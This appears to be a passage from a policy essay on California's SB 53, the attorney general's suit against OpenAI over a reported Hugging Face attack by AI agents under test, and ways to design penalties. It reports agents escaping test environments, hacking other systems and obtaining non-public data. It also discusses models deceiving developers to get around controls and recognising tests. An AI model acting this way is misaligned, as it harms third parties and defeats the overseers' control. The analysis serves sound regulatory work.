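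One category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The statute excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's account that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and did not merely exploit a flaw that nobody was watching.

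### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) details the complaint. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case in June, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

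Bonta argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models.

The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither depends on SB 53, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention it. Bonta could still use SB 53 to support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and a breach of SB 53 might count as unlawful.

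SB 53 lets California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seek fines but does not expressly let him obtain an order changing how a developer tests its models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that his suit seeks to make OpenAI implement monitoring systems and secure test environments. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 states that its duties do not limit remedies under other laws, so a developer sued under another law cannot defend itself simply by showing that it complied with SB 53.

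The nuisance claim could also apply to an inadequate safeguard that SB 53 does not punish. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than its benefits to society justify. A court could accept that argument even if OpenAI had never promised to secure its sandbox. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so it gives other developers another reason to say less.

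The requested civil penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities, which makes $5,000 per violation if both are liable. Again the total depends on what the court counts:

80 incidents × $5,000 = $400,000
17,000 automated actions × $5,000 = $85 million.

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. It is unclear whether a court would treat each one as a separate violation. The order to change OpenAI's testing could matter far more to the company than the fine.

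OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe.

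OpenAI has a point about being singled out. In July, KQED found only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed such failures, and the others' silence did not prove that their models had behaved better. OpenAI itself also supplied the figure of 80 incidents. A rival watching the case might look less closely for incidents of its own.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

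A lawsuit might produce a fuller account than the company's own reports. Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, quote Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who expects that the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal more about what happened. If the parties settle early, that evidence may not come out. SB 53 also sets no technical standard for safe testing, so a judge would have to decide what counts as safe.

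Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but private groups can try suing under other laws. On 29 September, a public interest nonprofit sued OpenAI over the same attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

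As of 5 December 2026, the European Commission was still preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported the day before that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

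The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, so it has more ways to change a developer's conduct than SB 53 gives California. But it may not be able to apply these powers to this kind of testing, which some lawyers argue falls under the AI Act's research exemption.

If they are right, the strictest of the current laws would not cover a stage of development at which models have already attacked other companies. In OpenAI's case, the Commission could argue that at least one of the models was a product and not only a research project, because OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside a more capable pre-release model. The exemption might still cover the test itself.

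### Ways to stop rewarding vagueness

One remedy is to require more specific frameworks. California lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but a developer can cover them in very general terms. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identifies the level of detail as one of the main choices California still has to make. Officials could ask for the exact condition that triggers each safeguard, the evidence for judging whether a model meets that condition, and the deadline for putting the safeguard in place.

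That would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would have had to write in advance whether high cyber risk alone would trigger the safeguards or whether the model also needed long-range autonomy, and to name the tests for autonomy. But a developer can write a precise promise that protects nobody, such as a promise to add safeguards only after a model has passed every existing hacking test.

An adequacy standard deals with that problem by making weak safeguards a breach in themselves. Return to the careful and careless developers, and keep the $1 million fine for a broken promise. Now add a $20 million fine for inadequate safeguards. If the careful developer has a 5% chance of incurring it and the careless one an 80% chance, their expected yearly fines become

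careful developer: $1 million + 5% × $20 million = $2 million
careless developer: $40,000 + 80% × $20 million ≈ $16 million.

The careless developer now has more to lose, but only if the regulator can distinguish it from the careful one. If both had a 40% chance of failing the adequacy test, the careful developer would still expect to pay more. Courts may also be reluctant to judge adequacy, as the judge in the Welsh school case was.

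California considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) says the bill would have prohibited developers from deploying models that failed defined safety tests. It describes the decision to leave such provisions out of SB 53 as political rather than technical. It also questions whether disclosure can work without performance standards and enforcement. A requirement to pass set tests would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be adequate, but developers could game the tests and models might recognise when they are being tested.

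Regulators could instead compare developers with one another. If four companies promise to test safeguards against skilled attackers and a fifth promises only to "consider" it, officials can ask the fifth to explain the difference, even if they do not know what the ideal test would be. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that this could achieve a lot, since copying the best existing commitments would triple the median score.

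Comparing companies only with one another won't reveal a decline if they all weaken their safety commitments together. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger lines. To detect such a decline, a regulator would have to compare each company with the best commitment any of them had made in the past, as well as with its current rivals.

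None of these remedies gives a developer a reason to report its own failures, but a lower fine for prompt disclosure could. A developer that faces an $80 million fine and a one in four chance of being caught expects to lose $20 million by keeping quiet. If the fine for a self-reported breach were $10 million, reporting would be cheaper. The discount should not apply to a developer that knew about the danger and carried on, or companies could treat the lower fine as the price of taking the risk.
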